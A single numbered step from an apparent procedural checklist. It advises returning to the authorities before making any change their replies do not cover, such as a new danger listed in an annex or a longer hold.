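9. Go back to the authorities before making any change that their replies do not cover, such as a new danger in the annex or a longer hold.
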